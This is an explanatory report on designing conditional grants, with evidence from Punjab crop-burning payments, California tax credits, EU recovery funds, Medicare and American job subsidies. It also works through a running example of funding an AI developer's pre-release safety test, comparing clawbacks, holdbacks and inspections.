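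In *Money (Not) to Burn*, Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues (2023) tested whether paying farmers part of a reward in advance would reduce crop burning. Farmers in the Indian state of Punjab burn rice stalks to clear their fields for wheat, and the smoke drifts as far as New Delhi. Before the experiment, only 13% of the farmers said they entirely trusted the government. The researchers randomly divided 171 villages into three groups for the 2019 season.

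| Villages | Offer to farmers |
|---|---|
| 51 | None |
| 58 | 800 or 1,600 rupees an acre, after an inspection confirmed that the farmer had burned nothing |
| 62 | 800 rupees an acre, with 25% or 50% of it in advance and the rest after the inspection |

Farmers kept the advance even if they later burned their fields, because the researchers thought it impractical to reclaim money from poor households. The advance therefore reduced the reward for complying, so under the deterrence condition it should also have reduced compliance. Instead, inspectors confirmed that 18% of farmers offered an advance complied, compared with 8.5% of those offered the standard contract. Farmers offered an advance also complied more often than those offered 1,600 rupees without one.

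Farmers had to request the inspection, so these figures leave out anyone who did not burn but never called. Jack and colleagues also estimated burning on every farm from satellite images. Offering an advance raised the share of farmers who burned nothing by about 8 percentage points compared with villages that received no offer. The standard contract had no detectable effect, which suggests it mostly paid farmers who would not have burned anyway. The satellite evidence for a difference between the two contracts is weaker, with a p-value of 0.07. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (2024), a later re-analysis, estimates that offering either kind of contract reduced burning by 14.1%, but does not settle which worked better.

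Contracts with an advance cost about three times as much per acre, partly because many farmers took the advance and still burned their fields. But they also prevented more burning, so each acre kept from burning cost about 4,050 rupees ($51), compared with 5,157 rupees ($64) under the standard contract, though the second figure is very uncertain.

Greater trust probably explains only part of the result. Paying half the money in advance cut the reward for complying from 800 rupees an acre to 400, so the expected reward was larger only if a farmer considered payment more than twice as likely. In a survey afterwards, farmers offered an advance were only 7 percentage points more likely to say they had trusted the researchers to pay. The advance may also have helped farmers who were short of cash to rent balers, machines that bundle the stalks, as most of those who stopped burning seem to have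 done. But renting one cost around 1,000 rupees an acre, far more than the advance, and farmers with and without an advance gave similar answers about the importance of cash.

An advance is less likely to have this effect on the AI developer, which already receives $6 million on signing. An advance may matter more to a small research group that cannot afford to start work without one. A funder could pay such a group's compliance costs in advance, as long as the funder holds back enough to deter a breach.

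### Building milestones

On a long project, milestone payments reduce the recipient's interest costs but leave less money to deter a breach near the end. Suppose the funder pays the $4 million in four equal instalments over the 18 months, with the last one due after the model's release. The developer's interest falls from $0.72 million to $0.45 million. But only $1 million is still unpaid when the developer decides whether to skip the test, which is enough to deter the developer only if skipping it saves less than $0.55 million. To deter the breach, the last payment has to be at least $3.64 million, whatever milestone payments come before it.

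The size of each payment should depend on what the recipient could gain by cheating or leaving at that point. If the main risk is that the recipient will abandon the project, the unpaid part of the grant should always at least cover the cost of the remaining work. Suppose a company has received 80% of its grant after a cheap planning stage and still faces 60% of the costs. It would do better to stop, unless it wants the finished project for its own sake.

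More frequent milestones limit how much the funder can lose between checks, but each check costs money. Suppose splitting the test in the running example into stages would let the funder safely release a quarter of a $3.64 million holdback six months early. The developer would save about $55,000 in interest, but the extra audit would cost $200,000. Milestones are more useful at points where the funder will learn something that could change its decision.

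This is especially true of research, where neither side knows at the start whether the project will succeed. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 40% chance of producing something worth $20 million. A funder that commits the whole sum loses $2 million on average. If the first $2 million of work reveals whether the project will succeed, the funder can stop after a bad result, and the average outcome becomes a gain:

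−2 + 0.4 × (20 − 8) = $2.8 million

The option to stop is worth much less if the milestone is easy. If half of the projects that will eventually fail pass it, the average gain falls to $0.4 million. If they all pass, the funder is back to losing $2 million. A missed research milestone should normally end the funding without triggering a clawback, because researchers would have a strong reason to hide bad results if they had to repay the money.

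The contract also needs to specify what evidence will release each payment and when the funder can check it. In Punjab, inspectors could reliably tell whether a farmer had burned a field only in the few days between clearing and ploughing, so the researchers made farmers responsible for calling an inspector in time. In the running example, the funder could ask the evaluators to send their report directly to it, with a digital fingerprint of the model they tested, so that a test of an earlier version would not release the payment.

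### Yearly milestones in California

The California Competes tax credit, the programme whose agenda included Nscale, combines milestones with clawbacks. Companies have five years to create the promised jobs and must keep them for three more, according to PPIC, a Californian policy research institute. They report every year, and the state can recover credits they have already claimed. NBER's *Local Tax Incentives for Job Creation* adds that the state can pause further credits if a yearly check shows that a company has missed its hiring goals.

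The state relies more on clawbacks as time passes. Suppose a company claims a $5 million credit in equal parts over five years. After two years, the state can withhold $3 million but would have to recover the other $2 million. After five years, it has nothing left to withhold, so only the threat of a clawback protects the jobs for the remaining three years.

Hyman, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Firm Responses to Hiring and Investment Subsidies*, measured the credit's effect by using the cutoff in the state's scoring formula. Applicants above the cutoff become eligible, and officials then choose among them. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so if those above it later grow faster, the credit is the likely cause. Hyman and colleagues found companies expanded in California in response to the credit, particularly in disadvantaged areas. PPIC's *Policies for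 Creating and Keeping Jobs in California* puts the increase in employment and payroll growth at up to 30% over three years. The programme offers $150 million to $200 million in credits a year.

Other companies in the same neighbourhoods seem to have benefited too. *A Hiring Incentive that Works* (Neumark, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that each subsidised job increased the number of people working in the neighbourhood by close to three. An earlier version of the study of companies, *Firm Responses to State Hiring Subsidies* (2022), found no strong evidence that the credit took jobs from other states.

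These results show that a subsidy with milestones and clawbacks can create jobs, but not how much the conditions contributed, because the companies that won credits received the money and the conditions together. California's previous programme, which it scrapped in 2013, had produced no net job growth. But the new programme also gave officials more freedom to choose promising companies, so the improvement may have come from better selection.

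### How recipients game milestones

The European Union has tried paying for milestones on a far larger scale. It created the Recovery and Resilience Facility (RRF) in 2021 to help member states recover from the COVID-19 pandemic, and by the end of January 2026 it had committed €577 billion in grants and loans. Apart from an initial advance, the European Commission pays governments for meeting agreed milestones and targets, regardless of what the work cost. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, has repeatedly found problems with this system.

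One problem is that recipients may do the easy work first. By the end of 2024, the EU had paid out 42% of the €650 billion then available, but governments had met only 28% of their 7,115 milestones and targets, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Lessons to be learned from the weaknesses of the RRF* (2025). That gap is weak evidence by itself, because the payments include the advance and the milestones vary in importance. An earlier audit, described in the Brussels Times' *EU auditors disagree with Commission about absorption of recovery funding*, raised the possibility that governments had left the hardest milestones until last.

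The evidence is clearer for public administration. The RRF allocated almost €50 billion to improving it, and the auditors found that governments preferred measures they could carry out quickly, such as digitalisation. Fakti.bg's *EU has missed the opportunity for structural reforms in public administration* reports that governments had substantially implemented only 14% of the EU's recommendations on governance, where deeper reforms are often necessary. Only 36% of the measures the auditors examined had produced significant results.

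Recipients can also meet targets without achieving the targets' purpose. The European Court of Auditors' *RRF traceability and transparency* (2026) criticises the milestones for measuring outputs instead of results and for not always covering the completion of a measure. eucrim's *Spotlight ECA Summarises its Criticism of Recovery and Resilience Facility* explains that the rules do not let the EU recover money when a government leaves a measure unfinished. A government can therefore collect the full payment without finishing a measure if the last milestone comes before completion.

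Some payments did not even meet the existing conditions. The European Court of Auditors found breaches in 6 of the 28 grant payments made in 2024 (*Errors in EU spending persist while debt burden increases*) and in 9 of 37 for 2025 (CaleaEuropeană.ro, *Curtea de Conturi Europeană cere UE să își facă temele*). Some of the 2025 breaches concerned procurement or state aid rules rather than missed milestones, and the counts do not measure how much of each payment was wrong.

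The auditors' most worrying finding is that governments could get their targets changed after requesting payment. Eunews' *Recovery Fund, EU Court of Auditors* (2026) reports that this happened in 13 of 32 amendments. In nine cases, the government requested the change only after requesting payment. The new targets matched what it had done, so the Commission could pay. The auditors also found five cases in which amendments removed all or part of a stage of the work, for example by replacing a finished output with preparatory steps.

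Funders face another commitment problem here, because they often have a short-term reason to agree to such changes. Suppose a recipient misses its last target and will abandon the project unless it receives the remaining $2 million. The project would be worth $5 million to the funder if finished and worth nothing if not. Refusing would cost the funder $3 million, and the benefit would come only later, when other recipients took their targets more seriously. Tony Murphy, the auditors' president, warned in The Brussels Times' *The devil in the details* that adjusting targets to actual progress means paying the same amount for less. The Commission has proposed a similar model for much of the EU's 2028–2034 budget.

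Some changes are reasonable, since inflation and supply shortages did delay many projects. A funder can allow such changes but accept requests only before the deadline, ask for evidence, and reduce the payment by at least what the recipient saves. If the AI developer wanted to replace the required test with one that cost it $1.5 million less, the funder should pay at least $1.5 million less. The funder does not need to add a penalty for the chance that a breach would go undetected, because the developer has asked openly. Such reductions are easier to agree on if the contract sets a price for each target. When the European Court of Auditors (2023) examined the RRF's control system, the Commission still had no method for calculating the financial effect of an unmet target.

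Paying for milestones also lets recipients keep the difference if the work costs less than expected. In four countries that the auditors studied closely, most completed measures had cost less than estimated. This may reflect efficiency, which fixed payments are supposed to encourage, or governments may have overestimated their costs. The Commission cannot easily tell which, because it does not ask for the actual cost of each measure. It believes the RRF's rules give it no legal basis to ask, while the auditors consider the rules unclear. The model also did little to simplify governments' payments to final recipients, since the governments in the auditors' sample generally still reimbursed actual costs.

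Holding back money also lets a funder respond when a recipient reverses a milestone it has already met. The Brussels Times' *Ireland secures €225 million in EU funds but carbon tax rollback criticised* (2026) reports that the European Commission approved Ireland's final payment request but plans to reduce the payment, because it found that Ireland had partly reversed three earlier milestones on carbon tax increases. If Ireland had reversed them after the final payment, the Commission would have had no later instalment to cut.

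### Withholding grants to enforce open access

Some research funders have withheld grant money to enforce a much simpler condition, that anyone must be able to read the resulting papers for free. In 2012 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, announced they would start doing this. Wellcome withheld 63 payments in about a year, according to Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (2014). NIH began delaying funds in July 2013 but did not record how many grants it affected.

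Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto later examined 1.3 million papers covered by the open-access rules of 12 funders. About two-thirds were free to read, according to The Publication Plan's *Do authors comply with funder mandated open access policies* (2018). infoDOCKET's *New research* (2018), which quotes their article, gives rates of around 90% for NIH and Wellcome but 23% for Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council.

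Enforcement may explain part of that difference, but compliance also varied by discipline, and NIH and Wellcome both fund biomedical research. Researchers in that field may be more used to sharing papers or have more money for publication fees. Physics Today also reports that Wellcome's compliance rate rose after it began withholding payments. That is somewhat better evidence because it compares the same funder before and after, although compliance might have risen anyway as open access became more common.

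Open access is unusually easy to enforce in this way. A funder can check with little effort whether a paper is free to read, and a researcher who has broken the rule can often fix this by making the paper available. Delaying payment is then enough to get the researcher to comply, and the researcher still receives the full grant. The AI developer cannot repair its breach so easily, because a test after release comes too late to keep a dangerous model from the public.

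## Choosing between clawbacks and monitoring

A funder that cannot repair a breach afterwards must decide how much to rely on checking the recipient beforehand. Governments face a similar choice in accident law. They can set safety rules and inspect for compliance in advance (regulation), or let people who suffer harm sue for damages afterwards (liability).

### Shavell's four considerations

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; journal version 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue, and how much each system costs to run.

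People often know more than regulators about the risks they create, which favours liability. In an example from Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), someone chopping down a tree knows far better than an official whether it could hit the neighbour's garage. Regulators may know more when assessing a risk takes medical or ecological expertise. For a funder, the equivalent question is who should decide what the recipient has to do. If an AI developer knows best which tests would expose its model's faults, the funder should leave the developer some choice of method. A funder that has already seen many models tested may do better to prescribe the test.

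The comparison with liability is imperfect. A party facing liability chooses its own precautions and pays for any harm, whereas a clawback for skipping a test enforces a precaution the funder chose. Knowledge therefore matters mainly when the funder writes the condition, and the other three considerations matter more when the funder decides how to enforce it.

Liability works well only if the party's assets are worth nearly as much as the harm it might cause, whereas regulation does not depend on this. Clawbacks depend in the same way on how much the funder could recover, so a funder that expects the recipient to spend everything should check before it pays.

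Companies also escape liability when harm is hard to trace, takes years to appear or is spread so thinly that no victim finds it worth suing. A skipped test may have no victim to complain about it. The recipient then faces a clawback only if an audit finds the breach and the funder is willing to act on it.

Liability costs less to administer than inspection because courts examine behaviour only after harm occurs. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) illustrates this with restaurants that can install sprinklers for $2,000. Sprinklers cut the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%, a fire does $100,000 of harm, and checking for sprinklers costs $500. If the fine for not having sprinklers is also $100,000, inspectors must visit at least 2% of restaurants for the expected fine to match the cost of installing them. These visits cost an average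 of $10 per restaurant. If a court checks only after a fire, a restaurant without sprinklers expects to pay $4,000 in damages, so it installs them. Fires then happen at 1% of restaurants, and checks cost an average of $5 per restaurant. Liability requires fewer checks because restaurants that comply are less likely to have the fire that triggers one.

A funder can copy this by auditing after incidents. Suppose something goes visibly wrong after 40% of untested releases and 10% of tested ones. If the funder audits only in those cases and can recover $10 million, a breach costs the developer an extra

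(0.4 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.05) × 10 = $2.35 million

That is more than the $2 million it saves, and the average audit cost for a compliant developer is $20,000 instead of $73,000. But the method works only if breaches cause visible trouble often enough and the funder accepts that trouble.

### Evidence from Medicare

Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, has tried both approaches. It pays for an ambulance to take a kidney patient to dialysis only if the patient cannot travel safely any other way. Between 2003 and 2017 it spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million of these rides, many of them for patients who could have taken a car. Prosecutors sued ambulance companies to recover the money, an approach known as "pay and chase". In 2014 Medicare also began requiring prior authorisation, under which companies had to document a patient's medical need before it would pay.

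*Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) compares clawbacks and monitoring by using the fact that lawsuits and prior authorisation reached different parts of the country at different times. Prior authorisation immediately and persistently cut ambulance rides by 68%, with no sign of harm to patients' health. Criminal cases reduced spending modestly and civil suits had no measurable effect, according to the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, also titled *Ambulance Taxis*.

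The reasons match two of Shavell's considerations. Prosecutors pursued only a few dozen of more than a thousand suspected companies, and the companies they beat often repaid less than half of what they owed, since a small company could dissolve. Costs also favoured prior authorisation over liability. Each lawsuit cost the government about $250,000, while nationwide prior authorisation would have cost less than $30 million a year and saved about $4.8 billion had it begun in 2003.

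The study compares advance checks with the lawsuits that prosecutors actually brought, so it doesn't rule out a clawback backed by frequent audits. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi 2023) examines Medicare audits that reclaim payments for unnecessary care. Most of the savings came from care that providers stopped giving rather than from reclaimed payments. A clawback can therefore deter when recipients expect an audit.

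### Using both

Shavell argues in a companion paper that it is usually best to combine liability with regulation. In his model, each party knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only the range and has to set one standard for everybody. That standard is too strict for the safest parties and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability adjusts to each party's risk, but it is too weak if some parties avoid being sued or cannot pay.

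In Shavell's numerical example, parties could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. A regulator acting alone should make each of them spend $86.12 on precautions. If they have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the regulator should lower the standard to $70, because most parties will spend more than that anyway for fear of being sued. With $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of suit, the best standard is $76. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of suit, liability adds nothing, so the best standard is again $86.12.

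Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, gave a different reason to combine the two, which applies even if every victim sues and every party can pay. It concerns uncertainty about what a court will consider careful enough. In Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen's 1987 draft of the article, a party chooses its level of precaution x to minimise

C(x) + P(x)·A(x)

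If a party has little idea how much precaution a court will require, taking slightly more hardly changes the probability that the court will later find its precaution inadequate. The party also expects to escape some of the accident losses, so it takes too little care. If it knows the standard almost exactly, a little more precaution sharply reduces that probability, so it takes too much care.

A minimum safety rule makes a party more careful because it excludes the lowest standards the court might have applied. The best minimum is below the ideal level of care, since liability induces the remaining care. If the party is already too careful, a rule makes matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the article, found that the argument needs one further, mild assumption.

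The same reasoning applies to a grant that requires "adequate safety testing" and leaves the funder to judge afterwards what was adequate. The funder can add a clear minimum requirement, such as an outside test of the version to be released, check that it has been met before paying, and keep the clawback for the broader duty. The running example already has a precise condition, so the case for combining instruments there depends on whether the developer can pay a clawback and whether it is likely to escape one.

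### Four designs

Four contracts for the same $10 million award show how these considerations work out.

| Design | Paid on signing | Held back | Checks | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clawback | $10 million | None | One audit after release, at random | What the funder can reclaim |
| Monitoring | $6 million | $4 million | Two inspections of every developer, midway and just before release | The $4 million |
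| Holdback | $6 million | $4 million | One audit after release, at random | The $4 million |
| Combination | $7 million | $3 million | One inspection just before release, at random | The $3 million and what the funder can reclaim |

With M for the money at stake and D for the amount by which a breach raises the chance of an adverse report, the deterrence condition becomes

q·D·M ≥ S

For a single check, D is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. Under monitoring, either inspection can stop the payments. If their errors are independent, a developer in breach has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance of passing both, and a compliant one has a 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% chance, so D is 0.9025 − 0.16 = 0.7425. This assumes that a developer planning to skip the test makes no preparations for it that an inspector could see midway. A developer that cancelled the test after the midway inspection would still face an expected loss of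 0.55 × 4 = $2.2 million at the last one.

The cost of each design is the average cost of checking a compliant developer plus the developer's interest, at 12% a year, on money held back for 18 months. The interest is $0.72 million on $4 million and $0.54 million on $3 million. The calculations leave out the threat of losing future awards and any delay between release and the final payment.

**A solvent developer and a clear condition.** The funder can recover everything it has paid.

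- Clawback: the audit rate is 36%, as before, and audits cost $0.07 million.
- Monitoring: 0.7425 × 4 = $2.97 million, which is enough. Inspections cost 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.2 = $0.39 million, because the second takes place only if the first finds nothing. With interest, the total is $1.11 million.
- Holdback: the audit rate is 91%, as before, and the total is 0.18 + 0.72 = $0.90 million.
- Combination: q = 2 / (0.55 × 10) = 36%. The total is 0.07 + 0.54 = $0.61 million.

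**A developer with few assets.** The funder can recover only $1 million of what it has paid.

- Clawback: even a certain audit threatens a loss of only 0.55 × 1 = $0.55 million, so it fails.
- Monitoring and holdback: the costs are still $1.11 million and $0.90 million, because neither depends on getting money back.
- Combination: the money at stake is 3 + 1 = $4 million, so q = 91%. The total is 0.18 + 0.54 = $0.72 million.

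**A weak test.** The developer is solvent, but each check detects only 20% of breaches and wrongly reports 10% of compliant developers. D falls to 0.10 with one check and to 0.9² − 0.8² = 0.17 with two.

- Clawback and combination: 0.10 × 10 = $1 million.
- Monitoring: 0.17 × 4 = $0.68 million.
- Holdback: 0.10 × 4 = $0.40 million.

All four are below $2 million, even with every developer checked.

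**Harm that cannot be undone.** The developer is solvent and the original error rates apply. Suppose an untested release does the public $20 million of harm on average, and 10% of developers will skip the test whatever the penalty, because they misread the condition or are sure they won't be caught. Under the combination, the funder now inspects every developer. Those caught before release run the test late, for reasons explained below.

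- Clawback: harm of 0.1 × 20 = $2 million, plus $0.07 million, is $2.07 million.
- Monitoring: harm of 0.1 × 0.16 × 20 = $0.32 million, plus $1.11 million, is $1.43 million.
- Holdback: harm of $2 million, plus $0.90 million, is $2.90 million.
- Combination: harm of 0.1 × 0.4 × 20 = $0.80 million, plus $0.20 million for the inspection and $0.54 million in interest, is $1.54 million.

The table gives the average cost per award for each design that deters. The last column includes the harm.

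| Design | Solvent developer, clear condition | Few assets | Weak test | Harm that cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clawback | $0.07 million | Fails | Fails | $2.07 million |
| Monitoring | $1.11 million | $1.11 million | Fails | $1.43 million |
| Holdback | $0.90 million | $0.90 million | Fails | $2.90 million |
| Combination | $0.61 million | $0.72 million | Fails | $1.54 million |

### What decides the ranking

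For a solvent developer, the clawback is by far the cheapest, because the funder audits only about a third of developers and nobody pays interest. A large sum at stake can replace frequent checking, but some checking is still needed because no clawback, whatever its size, deters developers if the funder never audits.

Monitoring has the opposite weakness, because inspections deter breaches only if the funder can then withhold or reclaim money, or impose some other sanction. If the funder had already paid the full $10 million to a developer that had since spent it, two inspections would still expose 84% of planned breaches, but the developer would lose nothing by being caught.

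The combination is the cheapest design for a developer with few assets because the funder can claw back the $1 million the developer could repay, and so can hold back less. It is also reasonable for a funder that cannot tell which developers are solvent. To deter those with few assets, such a funder has to inspect every developer at the 91% rate. The combination then costs $0.72 million per developer, about $0.65 million more than a plain clawback, which would deter only the solvent ones.

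No design works with the weak test, because a developer that complies is nearly as likely to lose its money as one that doesn't. One audit that was certain to happen would deter non-compliance only if at least $20 million were at stake (2 / 0.10). With $10 million at stake, three independent inspections would just be enough, since (0.9³ − 0.8³) × 10 = $2.17 million. But a compliant developer would then have a 27% chance of losing the award. Its average loss would be $2.71 million, more than the test costs, so it would probably decline the money. With $4 million at stake, no number of inspections would deter non-compliance if a single adverse report stopped the payments.

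The funder should therefore spend its money on a better test or choose a condition it can check. If an audit is certain to take place, raising the detection rate from 20% to 30% would be enough to deter a solvent developer.

### Harm that cannot be undone

When harm is irreversible, the timing of the check matters more than who holds the money. A clawback or holdback can punish the 10% of developers that skip the test regardless of the penalty, but the audit comes after the release. An inspection before release can find that the test was skipped while there is still time to run it.

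This works only if the funder does not cancel the whole payment as soon as it finds a breach, because the developer would otherwise have no financial reason to run the test. With $4 million unpaid, the funder can keep slightly less than $2 million as a penalty and pay the rest once the developer has run the test. The developer still loses almost $4 million in total, about half of it spent on the test, so the offer hardly weakens deterrence.

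A solvent developer doesn't need a holdback even here. The funder could pay the full $10 million on signing, inspect twice before release and rely on a clawback, at a total cost of 0.39 + 0.32 = $0.71 million. Monitoring, the cheapest design in the table, costs twice as much. Inspecting every developer once before release costs $127,000 more per award than auditing 36% of them afterwards. The inspection prevents an untested release in 6% of cases (0.1 × 0.6), so it is worth the extra cost if an untested release does more than about $2.1 million of harm.

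Accident law gives two more reasons to check in advance. Money cannot fully compensate people for death or serious injury, and *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that in such cases it may be best to combine safety rules with liability. Kolstad and colleagues suggest in a draft that advance rules should be used alone when a lawsuit cannot succeed, as may be the case for a new harm whose effects are unclear but possibly catastrophic.

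However, inspections tied to payment will not stop a developer that expects to gain $15 million by releasing before a rival, because it will give up the award and release anyway. Preventing the release requires the power to control it, which a funder may not have.

### Doubling the saving or the audit cost

If skipping the test saves the developer $4 million instead of $2 million, only the clawback and the combination still deter a solvent developer. The clawback requires an audit rate of 73% and costs $0.15 million, while the combination costs $0.69 million. Monitoring and the holdback fail because the developer would lose at most $2.97 million under monitoring and $2.2 million under the holdback. All four designs fail for a developer with few assets. A holdback would have to be at least $7.27 million (4 / 0.55) to work, and would cost $1.51 million in interest and audits. When the harm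 is irreversible, the combination becomes the best of the four at $1.54 million, followed by the clawback at $2.15 million.

Doubling the cost of a check to $0.4 million matters much less. For a solvent developer, the clawback now costs $0.15 million, the combination $0.69 million, the holdback $1.08 million and monitoring $1.50 million, so the ranking is unchanged. It is also unchanged for a developer with few assets. When the harm is irreversible, the combination becomes cheaper than monitoring, at $1.74 million against $1.82 million, because it uses one inspection instead of two.

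A funder should therefore put more effort into estimating what the recipient would save by breaching the conditions than into finding a cheaper auditor. The saving is also harder to estimate, because much of it may be the value of an earlier release, which the developer knows better than the funder.

### Learning and adaptation

These calculations treat the detection rate, the recoverable amount and the saving as fixed, but recipients can change all three, so a design that deters violations in its first year may no longer do so by its third. Recipients learn which records auditors read, as the Indonesian village officials may have done when they shifted from stealing money to hiring relatives. They can also move assets out of reach.

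The deterrence condition can at least show how much adaptation each design can withstand. With a false alarm rate of 5%, every developer checked and the original $2 million saving, each one stops working when the detection rate falls below a certain level:

- 25% for the clawback and the combination, if the developer is solvent
- 37% for monitoring
- 55% for the holdback, and for the combination if the developer has few assets

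A $4 million holdback therefore leaves almost no margin, since the detection rate starts at 60%. Raising the holdback to $5 million would lower the required detection rate to 45% and cost another $0.18 million in interest. The funder can also repeat some audits with different evidence to check whether its detection rate is falling and, if it is, change the design for later awards.

Recipients can adapt to enforcement without getting better at cheating. The providers in Shi's study invested in technology to assess whether care was medically necessary, which is what Medicare wanted. After prior authorisation began, many ambulance companies left the market and the rest specialised in dialysis rides, but the number of rides stayed down.

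The objection is stronger against the low ranking of monitoring, because the table leaves out the value of what the funder learns. Monitoring costs about $0.21 million more than the holdback for a developer with few assets. The midway inspection would make up that difference if it had just over a 5% chance of revealing that the project was no longer worth funding, which would save the remaining $4 million. That chance is probably higher for early research than for a nearly finished model that only needs a test.

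## Acting on a breach: recovery, waiver and misuse

All four designs assume that the funder acts on an adverse report, and funders often don't. If v is the chance that the funder goes through with a clawback after such a report, the deterrence condition becomes

v·q·(d − e)·R ≥ S

In the running example, deterring a solvent developer requires an audit rate of 36% if the funder acts on every report and 61% if it acts on three in five. If the funder acts on only one in three, even a certain audit would not deter the developer.

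Funders don't always recover their money after a breach. Sometimes the recipient has none left. In other cases the funder doesn't want to put the recipient's employees out of work, or the officials who approved the award would have to admit a mistake. Greg LeRoy, who runs the subsidy watchdog Good Jobs First, told The American Prospect that some officials worry so much about their state's reputation with business that they hesitate to enforce clawbacks even when they should.

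### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that socialist states kept rescuing loss-making enterprises, so managers gave little attention to losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. Economists have since applied the idea to market economies. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) reviews the theory and compares it with work on other commitment problems.

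Most early explanations of why funders keep paying for failing projects were political, such as a wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a lender interested only in profit can do the same. Suppose a funder pays for projects in stages of $5 million. Good projects finish after one stage, while poor ones need two and produce something worth $7 million. The funder would refuse a poor project if it could recognise one, because it would spend $10 million to get $7 million. But it learns which projects are poor only after spending the first $5 million. Finishing a poor project then costs another $5 million and yields $7 million, so the funder pays again. Applicants with poor projects expect this, so they apply.

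A credible threat to stop would keep these applicants away if they gain from a finished project and lose from an abandoned one. An applicant that profits from the first stage alone will apply anyway. Harsher penalties may not help either. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that a threat to jail the people running a project isn't very credible if the project needs them to finish it. The same is true of a threat to claw back money if doing so would bankrupt the recipient halfway through.

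Their solution is to divide the money among several lenders. Suppose the first lender can raise the chance a that a poor project pays off by monitoring it, at a cost k(a), and the project pays R if it succeeds. A lender that finances both stages chooses a to maximise

a·R − k(a)

If a second lender has to provide the other $5 million, it cannot see how well the first has monitored. It therefore asks for 5/â if the project succeeds, where â is its estimate of a. The first lender now maximises

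a·(R − 5/â) − k(a)

A funder that keeps less of the benefit of monitoring will monitor less, and the finished project will be worth less. If the value falls from $7 million to under $5 million, nobody will pay for the second stage, and applicants with poor projects will stay away.

It is odd for a funder to want weaker monitoring, and the arrangement also discourages excellent projects that take a long time to produce results. A funder of basic research would probably do better to tolerate some poor projects than to adopt it.

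### Why donors paid for reforms that did not happen

A similar failure occurs in foreign aid, where the funder has no prospect of profit. Under structural adjustment programmes, donors promised money to governments that agreed to economic reforms. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, examined about 200 of these programmes and found that the share of promised money donors paid out was unrelated to whether the government had carried out the reforms.

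Svensson's explanation is that donors first decide how much each country will get and only later whether to release it. By then the money has no other use, so withholding it seems to gain nothing. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) adds evidence on how aid officials are judged. Many country departments of Sida, the Swedish aid agency, did as much as 40% of the year's spending in the last two months of the budget cycle. Only 2% of the Sida staff interviewed for another study said that promotions depended on how well people's past projects had performed.

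His remedy is to promise a total sum to a group of countries and divide it according to how well each performs. Suppose a donor sets aside $10 million for each of five governments and one of them abandons its reforms. An official who withholds that government's $10 million has to explain why the money was not spent. If the five shared a budget of $50 million instead, the official could give that $10 million to the other four, which would complain if it went to the government that broke its promise. Comparing recipients also helps the donor distinguish bad policy from bad luck, such as a fall in world prices that affects all of them.

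The lack of correlation fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, and Svensson describes the evidence as preliminary. Countries could also collude, and managers might resist losing control of their budgets. When the condition is a safety test, the funder wants every AI developer to run it, but in a contest for a fixed sum, developers get no more if they all comply than if they all fail to the same degree. A shared budget suits safety tests better if the funder first excludes developers that missed the minimum and then redistributes their money.

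### The record of American job subsidies

American states often have the right to recover subsidies but no duty to do so. *Money-Back Guarantees for Taxpayers*, a Good Jobs First report (Mattera, Cafcas and colleagues, 2012), scored 238 state programmes that together cost more than $11 billion a year. Of these, 178 had some kind of penalty and another 41 paid only after the company had met the requirements. But in 84 of the 178, the rules contained exceptions or let officials choose whether to apply the penalty. Although 215 programmes required companies to report their results, agencies in 67 of them did not independently check the reports.

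Half of each programme's score came from its enforcement rules and half from the standards it set for jobs. The average state scored 49 out of 100, and the best, Vermont, scored 79. These scores measure rules more than practice. Mattera and colleagues wanted to measure how often agencies applied penalties, but many agencies said they had no data or refused to share it. The researchers instead checked which programmes published their penalties, and found only 14 that named the penalised companies and the amounts.

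Ohio has since provided much better data. A 2021 law requires the state auditor to check awards whose performance period has ended. In the year to June 2025, 39 of the 60 companies with job or payroll commitments missed at least one of them, according to the Ohio Auditor of State's *Report Shows Lack of Compliance Among Companies that Received State Loans* (2025). Some missed narrowly, including one that had created 96% of its promised jobs and exceeded its payroll target, but four had created none of theirs.

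The Ohio Auditor of State also followed up breaches from the three previous annual reviews. Its *Independent Accountant's Report on Applying Agreed-Upon Procedures* lists what the state's development department did about each of the 92 tax credits involved.

| Response | Tax credits |
|---|---|
| Ended the credit and reclaimed money | 5 |
| Ended the credit without reclaiming money | 4 |
| Reduced the rate or length of the credit | 31 |
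| Changed the targets or the deadline | 2 |
| Imposed no penalty because it judged compliance to be sufficient | 23 |
| Imposed no penalty because of market conditions | 1 |
| Took no action | 26 |

The five clawbacks totalled about $2.2 million, of which one company owed $1.5 million. In 12 of the 23 cases where the department judged compliance sufficient, the auditor did not receive the documents needed to confirm it. The department took no action on any of the 20 loans whose borrowers had broken their conditions. This inaction is less alarming because 17 of the borrowers were still up to date with repayments and two had repaid in full, though the state had forgiven the remaining loan.

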